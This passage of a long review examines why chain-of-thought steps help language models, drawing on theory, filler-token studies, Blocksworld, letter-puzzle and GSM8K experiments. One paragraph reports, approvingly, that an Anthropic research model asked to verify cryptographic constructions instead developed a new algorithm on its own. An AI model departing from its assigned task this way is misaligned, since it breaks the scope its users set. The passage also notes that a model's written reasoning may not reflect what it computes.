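| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Models that wrote the running product after each element were right every time on inputs of up to 128 elements, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the written products with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance level.

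They also proved that no training method can avoid this. If the text before the answer does not depend on the model's own steps, the model cannot outperform the best fixed-depth circuit, which does no better than chance on this task once the input is long enough.

### What the theorems leave open

The negative results hold for every transformer, but the positive ones show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this does not mean a model can learn to use its steps well. Their construction assumes an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual architecture. Li and colleagues store the entire circuit in the vectors that encode each token's position, with a different circuit for every input length, an arrangement nobody expects training on web text to produce.

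The experiments show the same gap between what a network could compute and what it learns. In another group that He and colleagues tested, a fixed-depth circuit could solve the task perfectly without steps, but models trained without steps learned only part of the solution and guessed the rest. He and colleagues also trained models to write only every second, fourth or later product, and these models in effect learned nothing. Limited depth probably doesn't explain this failure, since one pass through four layers can handle about 30 elements and each of the shorter intervals requires only a few.

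A more serious problem for the computing view is that typical word problems are short. The cafeteria problem takes two operations, and GSM8K problems take only several. Large models have dozens of layers, so the theorems don't rule out solving such problems in one pass. He and colleagues gave their task in words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. With only four rotations to combine, it scored 62% with its full chain of thought and at most 3% without. A two-layer network trained for the task can track eight elements in one pass, so Qwen3-32B surely has enough layers for four and had just not learned to combine them that way.

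The theorems therefore explain why written steps must help on long enough serial problems, but explaining why they help on short ones requires an account of what training produces.

### Errors that multiply

The model may be able to do everything in one pass, but badly. Writing out the steps would then help by raising *p* in the formula *pⁿ* from *NN Inner Monologue*, where *p* is the chance of getting a single step right. The serial account gives a reason to expect this, since each written step starts from a stored result and can use all the model's layers, while unwritten steps have to share a single pass through them.

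Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to *s*. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of a fully correct chain, this gives a length of about 7 steps at *p* = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so small gains in per-step accuracy allow much longer chains.

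They also tested the assumptions behind it, which are that *p* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off, fell below an even chance of a perfect run within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above an even chance until about turn 69.

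Accuracy on single steps fell as the task went on, partly because of the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the history to vary the share of wrong totals, and the model did worse at turn 100 when that share was higher. Larger models were no less prone to this, but reasoning models did not show it. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training is the cause, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. An early mistake in a chain of thought gives the model a wrong result to build on, and it also makes the text look like careless work, so document selection works against the computation.

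The single-turn comparison is the most relevant to chain of thought. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. Some of that difference must come from R1's extra training rather than its written steps.

### Facts that never appeared together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trace the benefit of written steps to the training text. Most documents cover a few closely related things, a property the paper calls locality. An encyclopaedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages mention France and an oceanic climate together. A model may therefore know both facts and still do badly on "What is the climate of France's capital?" unless it writes "Paris" first.

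A small case shows the size of the effect. Let A, B and C each be true or false, and let A affect C only through B. Suppose that P(B|A) = 0.9, P(C|B) = 0.8, P(C|not B) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.5. Going through B gives

P(C|A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A model that has seen A with B, and B with C, can learn all the numbers on the right. If it has never seen A with C, it has no direct evidence of how they are related, and its best guess may be the overall frequency of C:

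P(C) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Writing B down replaces one estimate that the model learned badly with two that it learned well, but it adds no new information. The 0.74 is an average over many chains. Nine times in ten, the model writes that B is true and then gives C a probability of 0.8, and otherwise it gives C a probability of 0.2.

Their theorem covers a chain of variables, Y₁ to Y_N, in which each depends only on the one before. The training data contains only neighbouring pairs. The model *q* minimises

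R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where H is cross-entropy, *p* is the distribution of the training data and *u* is the uniform distribution over all possible sequences. The second term pulls the model towards treating every value as equally likely. For neighbours, the best *q* is a blend of the true conditional probability and the uniform one. For variables that never appear together, the data exerts no pull and *q* is simply uniform. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate variables then always gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly.

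In the small case, suppose the blend puts a weight of 0.8 on the truth. The model then learns 0.82 for P(B|A), 0.74 for P(C|B) and 0.26 for P(C|not B). Estimating P(C|A) through B gives 0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.26, or about 0.65, which is below the true 0.74 but much closer to it than 0.50. The theorem guarantees that steps help, but the benefit can be very small, because each further link would shrink the advantage by another factor of 0.8, leaving only about a tenth of it after ten links.

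Prystawski and colleagues generated random networks of 100 true-or-false variables and kept ten in which distant variables were strongly related. From each network they produced a million short texts, with lines such as "X42=1", and trained a small version of GPT-2 on them from scratch. A typical text contained one variable and its near neighbours, with a fifth of them dropped at random. In each network, 25 strongly related pairs never appeared in the same text. The model then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other.

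They compared four ways for the model to reach an answer. It could answer directly, fill in the ideal intermediate variables first, fill in irrelevant ones, or fill in variables it selected itself until it reached the target. They also trained control models on two other kinds of text. In one, the variables that appeared together were neighbours in a different network, so they had little to do with each other. In the other, each text contained nearly all the variables.

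| Training text | Do steps help on the unseen pairs? | Squared error of direct answers on pairs seen together | Freely written steps capture the whole connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| True neighbourhoods | Yes | 0.003 to 0.004 | 70% |
| Neighbourhoods from another network | Not reliably | 0.052 to 0.056 | 34% |
| Nearly all variables | Hardly | 0.013 | 69% |

When the training text used true neighbourhoods, the model's own steps worked almost as well as the ideal ones, and irrelevant steps gave no benefit. Pairs that had appeared together needed no steps, because direct answers for them were already nearly perfect. Local text also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained on it that wrote steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw nearly everything, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to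 match that accuracy with direct answers.

Direct answers fall back to the overall frequency less consistently than in the small case. When the neighbourhoods came from the wrong network, direct answers were close to the overall frequency, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 to 0.03. With true neighbourhoods the difference was about 0.115, not far below the 0.124 to 0.134 for answers with relevant steps, so those models had evidently learned a good deal about pairs they had never seen. The theorem also predicts a fallback to the uniform distribution rather than the overall frequency. Prystawski and colleagues do not explain this mismatch, which does not arise in the small case because both are 0.50.

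This is unusually good evidence about base models, because the model was trained only to predict the next token, with no reward for reasoning. It still wrote useful steps when the structure of its training text made them likely. The evidence is weaker for few-shot prompting, because the prompts contained no worked examples, and Prystawski and colleagues think their results apply mainly to zero-shot cues. The training data also came from a network of 100 switches, which is very different from English text.

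Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ran a similar test in English with instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two others on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the separate facts and could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote "Hay" first. Without that step they did no better than chance, even though their training included direct answers to hundreds of similar questions about other couples. When the two facts came from the same document, the models could sometimes combine them without writing the spouse's name first.

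The results so far match the locality account, but another does not. When Llama learned one fact in fine-tuning and the other in pretraining, it got about 20% of the combined questions right without written steps, although the two facts had never appeared together. A model can therefore sometimes combine facts that were separate in its training text without writing out the steps.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model stores "Hay" in one form as the answer to a question about Russ, but that looking up a birthplace requires the name in another form. Writing the name turns it from an output into an input. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain the 20%. They did test a simpler idea, that the second fact is stored in too early a layer to be used after the model retrieves the first, but training the facts into layers in the right order did not help.

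### Dots instead of steps

Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not work as well as written reasoning, which suggests that extra processing alone did not explain the benefit in their models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) later asked whether a model could learn to use the dots.

"Let's Think Dot by Dot" includes a task that gives a list of digit strings and asks whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. The strings 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. Given twelve three-digit strings, a four-layer model answered correctly 100% of the time after a row of dots and 66% of the time, roughly chance, without the dots. On an easier task about pairs, it reached 93.6% with dots, 95.1% with written steps and 78.7% with neither.

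The dots work because the task splits into independent parts that can be computed in parallel. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of strings, and the next can look for a third that cancels the sum. Filler adds columns but no layers, so a transformer with any polynomial number of dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

Learning to use the dots was hard. Models trained only on dots did no better than models without them. To benefit, models had to train on a mix of dots and written solutions that listed all the pair sums. Written solutions didn't help if later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning.

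Pfau and colleagues thought that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but some later ones do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 fairly easy competition problems and had it answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 placed between the question and the answer. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning it solved about 91%, so filler produced about an eighth of the gain that reasoning did. The effect is also inconsistent, and on generated arithmetic problems filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

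In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for chain of thought. On small systems of equations, filler dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. When they translated the hidden states at each dot into the tokens they most resembled, the intermediate values of the calculation appeared among those tokens. To check that the model used these values, they copied the states at the dots from one question into another on a simpler task. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second.

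Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots seem to give the model more room for what it already does in a single pass, as the theory predicts, so most of the benefit of written steps must come from their content.

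### Passing the steps to another model

If the text itself holds the results, a different model should be able to use them. In May 2026, Cheng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning that Travels* with seven reasoning models. Three stronger models wrote out their reasoning, and four weaker ones received increasing portions of it, from none to all. Some of the problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. On their own, the weaker models solved 16% to 46% of these, and the stronger ones 70% to 84%.

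When given the complete reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger ones on average. This gives the computing view only limited support, because most complete reasoning states the answer, so a weak model only needs to copy it. When the weaker models had to answer immediately from part of the text, 94.5% of their first successes came after the correct answer had appeared in it, so a half-finished calculation was of little use to a model that could not continue it.

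When the models could go on reasoning, 88% of first successes came before the answer appeared. From these, Cheng and colleagues excluded problems that the weaker model could have solved anyway, then used a language model to sort the remaining 494 by the kind of help the text had given. In 235, the text supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 234, it supplied progress, such as a derived constraint or a partial result. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The language model's labels matched the researchers' in 42 of 50 checks, so the even split is approximate.

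The computing view predicts that partial results will help the next model. A description of the approach is closer to Reynolds and McDonell's task location, since it indicates which of the model's abilities to use without doing any of the calculation. Both seem to matter, at least for reasoning models on hard mathematics.

### Combining the two views

Document selection and computation answer different questions, so they fit together easily. In the mixture formula, the prompt determines how likely the text is to be a worked solution. What the formula took for granted was that answers in worked solutions are more accurate. Writing *s* for a particular sequence of steps, that accuracy is

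p(answer | prompt, worked solution) = Σ_s p(s | prompt, worked solution) × p(answer | prompt, worked solution, s)

In Hu and colleagues' ideal case, this sum equals the probability of the same answer given directly. A real model computes the direct probability in one pass, from what it happened to learn, so the two can differ. In the case of A, B and C, the sum is 0.74 and the direct probability is 0.50. The gap between the invented figures of 60% for worked solutions and 15% for answer lists would have the same cause.

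Branwen's speculation that written working is rare combines the two views, because a model imitates immediate answers by default and often can't compute them in one pass. Prystawski and colleagues add that the same training text can supply both the habit of writing relevant steps and the knowledge that makes them reliable.

The views still make different predictions about the prompt that establishes a careful source but demands the answer at once. If most of the benefit comes from computation in the written steps, this prompt should help very little. The computing view also implies that a cue cannot help if the model never learned the links. The networks trained on the wrong neighbourhoods could write any number of steps, but they had not learned any reliable ones.

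## The view that models copy the form of reasoning

The networks trained on the wrong neighbourhoods could write steps that looked like useful ones but didn't help them reach the right answer. Some researchers think chain-of-thought prompting often works this way. In their view, a model given worked examples produces text that resembles reasoning, and it reaches the right answer only if the question is close to the examples or to its training text.

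The copying view and document selection both hold that the prompt calls up text the model has already learned to write, but they disagree about whether a general procedure comes with that text. Reynolds and McDonell thought that a good prompt locates a task the model can already perform, which suggests a procedure that works on new cases. According to the copying view, the model has only learned what solutions to common problems look like and fills in the pattern.

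The two views predict different results on unfamiliar problems. A model that has a general procedure should still solve problems with extra steps or a small change to the task, while one that copies the form should fail even though its text looks right. Wei and colleagues saw something like this failure in small models, which wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. But when they read 50 chains in which their largest LaMDA model (137 billion parameters) had reached the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, the steps were also correct in 48.

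The Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, is another case where models copy the form of reasoning but fail at the task. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025), several leading models imitated the style of worked examples but often missed the solution. However, the game takes trial and error, and a tidy worked solution usually leaves out the failed attempts, so a model that imitates one may be writing the wrong kind of document for the task.

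### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how closely the examples have to match the question. The tests used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a player moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. In the easiest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the player only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn.

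They wrote several prompts, from very general to very specific, and tried them on 261 of these easy problems. All three models were instruction-tuned.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Easy stacking examples, direct answers | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Examples that justify each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
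| Examples of a method for easy stacking only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The goals were stacks of up to 20 blocks, while the examples showed stacks of two or three. Accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the models received. A conventional planning program solves all of these problems. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models had matched patterns in the examples rather than learned a general method from them. They added that only the most specific prompt kept close to its full benefit.

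Their own numbers do not support that last claim. The general method takes all the stacks apart and then rebuilds them, so it applies to every Blocksworld problem. It still brought GPT-4 to 51.3%, and with Claude 3 Opus it beat the specific prompt by more than 12 points.

The result for the prompt that justified each move is even harder to reconcile with the copying view. This prompt described the state of the blocks before and after every move and explained why the move was allowed, so it had much of the form of reasoning. But it gave no method for choosing the next move and hardly helped. Both prompts that contained a usable method helped all three models, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered.

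The drop on taller stacks is better evidence for copying, although a model that follows the right method but sometimes makes mistakes would also fail more often on long problems. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of completing 20 steps correctly is about 36%.

### Problems longer than the examples

Wei and colleagues had reported success on problems longer than the examples in the prompt. In one task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples used two-word names, while the tests used names of three and four words. In the other task, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The test problems again involved more people than the examples.

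On these longer problems, direct-answer prompts failed at both tasks. With chain of thought, accuracy rose with model size but stayed lower than on problems as long as the examples, which the largest PaLM model solved almost perfectly. PaLM is a base model, so this is direct evidence that a model can apply examples to longer problems without any training to follow instructions. However, the problems were only one or two words longer than the examples, and a model could handle that by slightly extending a pattern.

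Stechly and colleagues extended the same tasks much further, using GPT-4-Turbo. On the letter task, with lists of up to 20 words, worked examples raised average accuracy from 10% to 51%, but the advantage shrank quickly as the lists grew. On long lists, the answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The researchers took this as a sign that the examples had changed the style of the output without teaching the model a procedure.

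Changing the task also lowered accuracy. When the model had to join the last vowels instead of the last letters, accuracy was 27% with worked examples and 5.75% with direct answers. In another version, the letter to take depended on the word's place in the list, so "Amy Brown" would give "Ar". Accuracy was 26% with worked examples and 1.8% without. The examples still helped considerably on these unusual versions, but the model was wrong about three times in four.

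Results on the coin task were much better. With Wei and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems of up to four steps, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps. Stechly and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since it requires little more than counting the flips. They may be right, but the model was still applying a procedure to problems many times longer than the examples. To explain both results, the copying view would have to predict which procedures extend to longer problems.

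Stechly and colleagues designed an arithmetic test to rule out the simplest alternative, that small errors add up. The models had to simplify nested expressions in which every number and intermediate result was a single digit, so only 118 operations could occur. Five models, including GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right when tested on each separately, yet GPT-4-Turbo failed on long expressions. The researchers inferred that the models had not learned the method from the examples.

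That doesn't follow, because each step in a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression correctly. If it got each step right 97% of the time, it would solve only about 41% of 29-step problems. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy on a single step falls as a task goes on, so perfect scores on isolated sums are weak evidence of accuracy at step 20.

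### Letter puzzles and the training distribution

All of these experiments are limited because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models had seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on artificial puzzles. They hypothesized that a chain of thought approximates the reasoning text in the training data, so it should fail as test questions become less like that data.

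The puzzles apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given the string APPL followed by F1 and F2, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN. Zhao and colleagues changed one aspect of the puzzles at a time and counted how often the output was exactly right.

| What changed | Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Exactly right |
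|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same pairs of operations | Same pairs of operations | 100% |
| Combination | F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One new operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
| Two new operations | F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 0% |
| Text length | Four letters | Two, three, five or six letters | 0% |
| Number of steps (fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B) | Two | One or three | 0% |
| Format (fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B) | Clean questions | 5% noise | 32.3% |
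| Format (fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B) | Clean questions | 30% noise | 1.1% |

The errors look much like copying. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, was tested on applying F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly gave UHFC for the first step, then wrote F2 where the question had F1 and shifted the letters. A model trained on four-letter strings gave a four-letter answer when the question used a five-letter string.

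Some models reached the right answer through the wrong steps. The operations F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained on one order and tested on the other could write out the steps in the order from its training and still get the right answer. Its answers were 100% correct, although its intermediate steps were 0% correct. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, whose order does matter, the answers were wrong as well.

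Two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that has never seen F2 cannot infer what the symbol means, and neither could a person. The same problem affects a test in which the training strings used only the letters A to M and the questions used only N to Z. The noise in the format tests often changed the letters or operations themselves, which can damage the content of the question as well as its presentation.

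The new combination is a fair test because the models had seen both operations in both positions, just never F2 twice in a row. They failed it, but they had seen only three combinations in total, so they could do perfectly in training by memorising three routines. Prystawski and colleagues trained their networks on much more varied text, and those networks did use intermediate steps to connect variables they had never seen together. Whether a model learns steps it can recombine may depend on how varied its training text is.

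The length result may have a similar cause, since training only on four-letter strings gives a model no evidence that strings can have other lengths. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the training text so that its effective length varied, the models handled new lengths better.

They also found that a model quickly learned a new combination after further training on a tiny share of the missing data, about 0.015%. If that is a share of all 456,976 four-letter strings, it is roughly 69 examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. The result could equally mean that the model had learned the separate operations and needed very little further training to combine them.

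Theory adds little here. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of the form

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for sampling

where B is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution. If none of the test puzzles could have appeared in training, then Δ = 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the worst possible error. The new combinations and new lengths are all like this. The theorem would therefore allow perfect accuracy on them and cannot explain the failures.

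Toy models may not represent large ones, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern at every size they tried, from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, which scored 8.5% and 0.01% on new combinations. But the fine-tuning used about three million examples of one narrow puzzle (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), and that much repetition could teach any model a rigid template.

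The study also measures distance from the training data, whereas a few-shot prompt is meant to steer a model after training. It shows that a network can learn the form of reasoning without learning a general procedure, but it does not show whether a model pretrained on the web has done the same.

### Steps borrowed from another maze

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) take the argument further in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thought. They accept that this text improves accuracy, but deny that it has to mean anything to a reader or lead to the answer by logic a reader could follow. They write mainly about reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose training usually rewards a correct final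 answer regardless of what the steps contain.

Their main evidence comes from small transformers that the same group trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the resulting path. Because the algorithm follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step a model wrote. The validity of the steps was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path, especially on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

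They then trained models on swapped records, in which each maze was paired with the search steps for a different one. Accuracy was high when the records were all correct or all swapped, and it dipped only when the two were mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the steps mean. The group also fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, and training on incorrect steps with correct answers worked better than training on correct steps.

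The length of the text was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long records for a space with no walls, sometimes until it reached its length limit.

They propose that the intermediate text may work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A for which

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

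and further training teaches the model to write such text for itself. Nothing in the formula requires A to make sense to people. The proposal is speculative, and the inequality alone doesn't separate the three explanations, because A could identify a kind of document, store a partial result or do something else entirely.

The swapped mazes are hard to explain on the computing view, since the steps for one maze cannot hold partial results for another. But a path is a long series of moves, and the model can read each move before choosing the next, so these models may have done their serial computation while writing the answer. The task used by He and colleagues did not allow this, and accuracy fell to chance when filler or random tokens replaced the running products.

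The result also transfers poorly to prompted base models. Swapping the records removes the link between steps and answers from the training data. In ordinary textbooks that link is mostly intact, and learning it helps a base model predict such text. Worked examples with invalid steps are a closer test of prompting because they don't change the model's training.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They accept that intermediate text can have a meaning people can interpret, but think this meaning may be a by-product of imitating human writing and that users shouldn't rely on it. A model could therefore have a general procedure even if its written reasoning doesn't reflect what it computes.

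### New proofs

The most striking evidence against the copying view is what newer systems have achieved. Apple researchers reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Quanta Magazine contrasts this critique with the gold medals that such models went on to win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model also solved a famous open problem.

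A result from October 2026 is harder still to explain as copying. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³, respectively. After decades without a real improvement in either exponent, computer scientists hypothesized that none was possible for either problem, and they used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take time n^1.9992 and n^2.9995.

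An employee asked an internal Anthropic research model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the central algorithm, in one session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and an Anthropic model verified the main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

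No existing text contained this solution for the model to copy. As a defender of the copying view could point out, the ingredients were familiar, since the algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices and relies on known links between problems. But the model put them together in a new way, which Zhao and colleagues' models failed to do with familiar operations. The combination wasn't obvious either, because Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

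The proof is less of a problem for Kambhampati and colleagues, who recommend outside verification instead of trusting the written reasoning. Lean provided that verification for the theorems, but not for the 16 million tokens that came before them.

This reply concerns models that developers have trained further to reason, not base models prompted with a few examples. Further training can reward a procedure for working on new problems, which a base model could only have learned by predicting existing text. For base models, the clearest result on longer problems is still the PaLM result, which only covers problems of up to four words.

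## Which features of worked examples matter

A worked example contains a question, some sentences, some equations and an answer, in a fixed order. Any of these features could account for the success of few-shot chain-of-thought prompts. To find out which ones matter, researchers have changed one at a time and measured how much of the improvement in performance remains.

### The gain from eight examples

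PaLM 540B, a base model, solved 56.9% of GSM8K problems under greedy decoding when prompted with eight worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand. It solved 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers, without the steps. The higher score slightly exceeded the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues achieved with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier, although nobody had tuned the wording of the examples.

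Almost all of the gain came on problems with several steps. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K and on the four parts of MAWPS, a collection of arithmetic word problems that includes MultiArith.

| Problems | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one operation) | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| SingleEq (one equation) | 86.5% | 92.3% |
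| MultiArith (several steps) | 42.2% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K (several steps, harder) | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM had little room to improve on the one-step problems because it already solved about 94% of them directly. LaMDA 137B, a weaker Google model designed for dialogue, had more room but also gained little. Worked examples raised its SingleOp score only from 73.2% to 76.2%, while its MultiArith score rose from 7.6% to 44.9%. The computing view predicts this difference, because a problem with one operation has no intermediate result to write down.

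Wei and colleagues also ran the equations in PaLM's replies through a calculator and corrected the results. This raised GSM8K accuracy only to 58.6%, which means that few of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

### Equations, dots and reversed order

Wei and colleagues then replaced the steps in their examples with three alternatives. They ran most of these tests on LaMDA 137B because queries to PaLM were expensive, but PaLM showed a similar pattern on GSM8K.

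| What the examples contain | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 5.8% | 49.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 46.6% | 57.9% | 77.5% | 99.6% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 45.9% | 50.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 7.2% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 38.6% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 50.2% |

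The equation-only prompt tests whether the sentences matter. On ASDiv, another set of short word problems, an equation alone produced nearly the whole gain, but on GSM8K it produced none. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K questions are too hard to turn directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With full steps in the prompt, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 and reached the correct total of 9.

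LaMDA mistakenly took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, but its equation, 4 + 20 × 0.25, still equals 9, the correct answer. Its answer was wrong because it evaluated the equation incorrectly. An equation like this puts every operation in one expression, so removing the sentences also removes the intermediate results. The test therefore can't show whether the model needed the language or those results.

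Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (*Text and Patterns*, 2022) ran the complementary test on PaLM 62B, a smaller version of the same base model. On GSM8K, the model scored 10.0% with equation-only examples, about the same as with direct answers (10.1%). It scored 21.5% with sentence-only examples and 27.4% with examples that had both. The sentences still stated intermediate results, such as "that is 4 more toys", so this result also fits the computing view.

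The sentences also seem to help the model choose the right operation. One question asks how much a crocodile will grow in 13 years if it grows 8 inches in 4 years. With equation-only examples, PaLM multiplied 8 by 13. With full examples, it first calculated that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year.

Dots give the model extra processing but no intermediate results to read back. Each example had as many dots as its equation had characters. Accuracy stayed close to the direct-answer level on every task in the table, so extra processing alone was not enough to improve it much.

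Putting the steps after the answer is the most informative change. The examples keep every word of the solution, so they still look like a careful writer's work, but the model has to answer before it writes any steps. Wei and colleagues used this change to test whether the steps merely activate relevant knowledge from pretraining, in which case their position should matter little. The gain disappeared on all five tasks, and accuracy on the last-letters task fell to zero.

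This counts against the selection view as a complete explanation, because a careful source brought no gain when the model had to answer immediately. Even if a text with the answer first is a different kind of document, as a defender could reply, its answers should be about as accurate as those at the end of a solution, just like the answers at the back of a textbook.

### Asking for a justification afterwards

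In *Post-Reasoning* (May 2026), Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria reported gains from what looks like the same arrangement. They told 13 instruction-tuned models to answer immediately and then justify the answer, and compared this with asking for the answer alone. Accuracy rose in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The average relative improvement was 15.6%, which would raise a score of 20% to about 23%.

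The justification comes too late to have caused this, so the instruction must have. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model computes in advance some of what it will need for later tokens, so having to justify its answer affects how it computes that answer. Another explanation, from the selection view, is that answers with justifications tend to come from more careful writers.

Sin and colleagues also tried asking for a summary or a confidence rating after the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, asking for a summary averaged 32.6% and asking for a confidence rating averaged 34.5%, compared with 35.9% for a justification. The kind of text requested after the answer therefore seems to matter, but either explanation could account for the difference.

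The study's results do not conflict with those for reversed examples. GSM8K is the only mathematics benchmark the two have in common, and the ten open models gained an average of only about 0.1 percentage points on it, with four doing worse. Reversed examples also had almost no effect on LaMDA's GSM8K score. The study's gains were mostly on other benchmarks, such as the AMC, a series of American school competitions, where the average gain was about 3.3 points.

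These gains are also small compared with the usual effect of writing steps first, although Sin and colleagues did not include steps-first prompting in their main comparison. Only one of their 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved more GSM8K problems when it gave a justification after the answer (60.3%) than PaLM 540B did in 2022 when it wrote its steps before the answer. If the selection explanation is right, these few points are roughly what a more careful framing adds without written working.

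### Other writers and other examples

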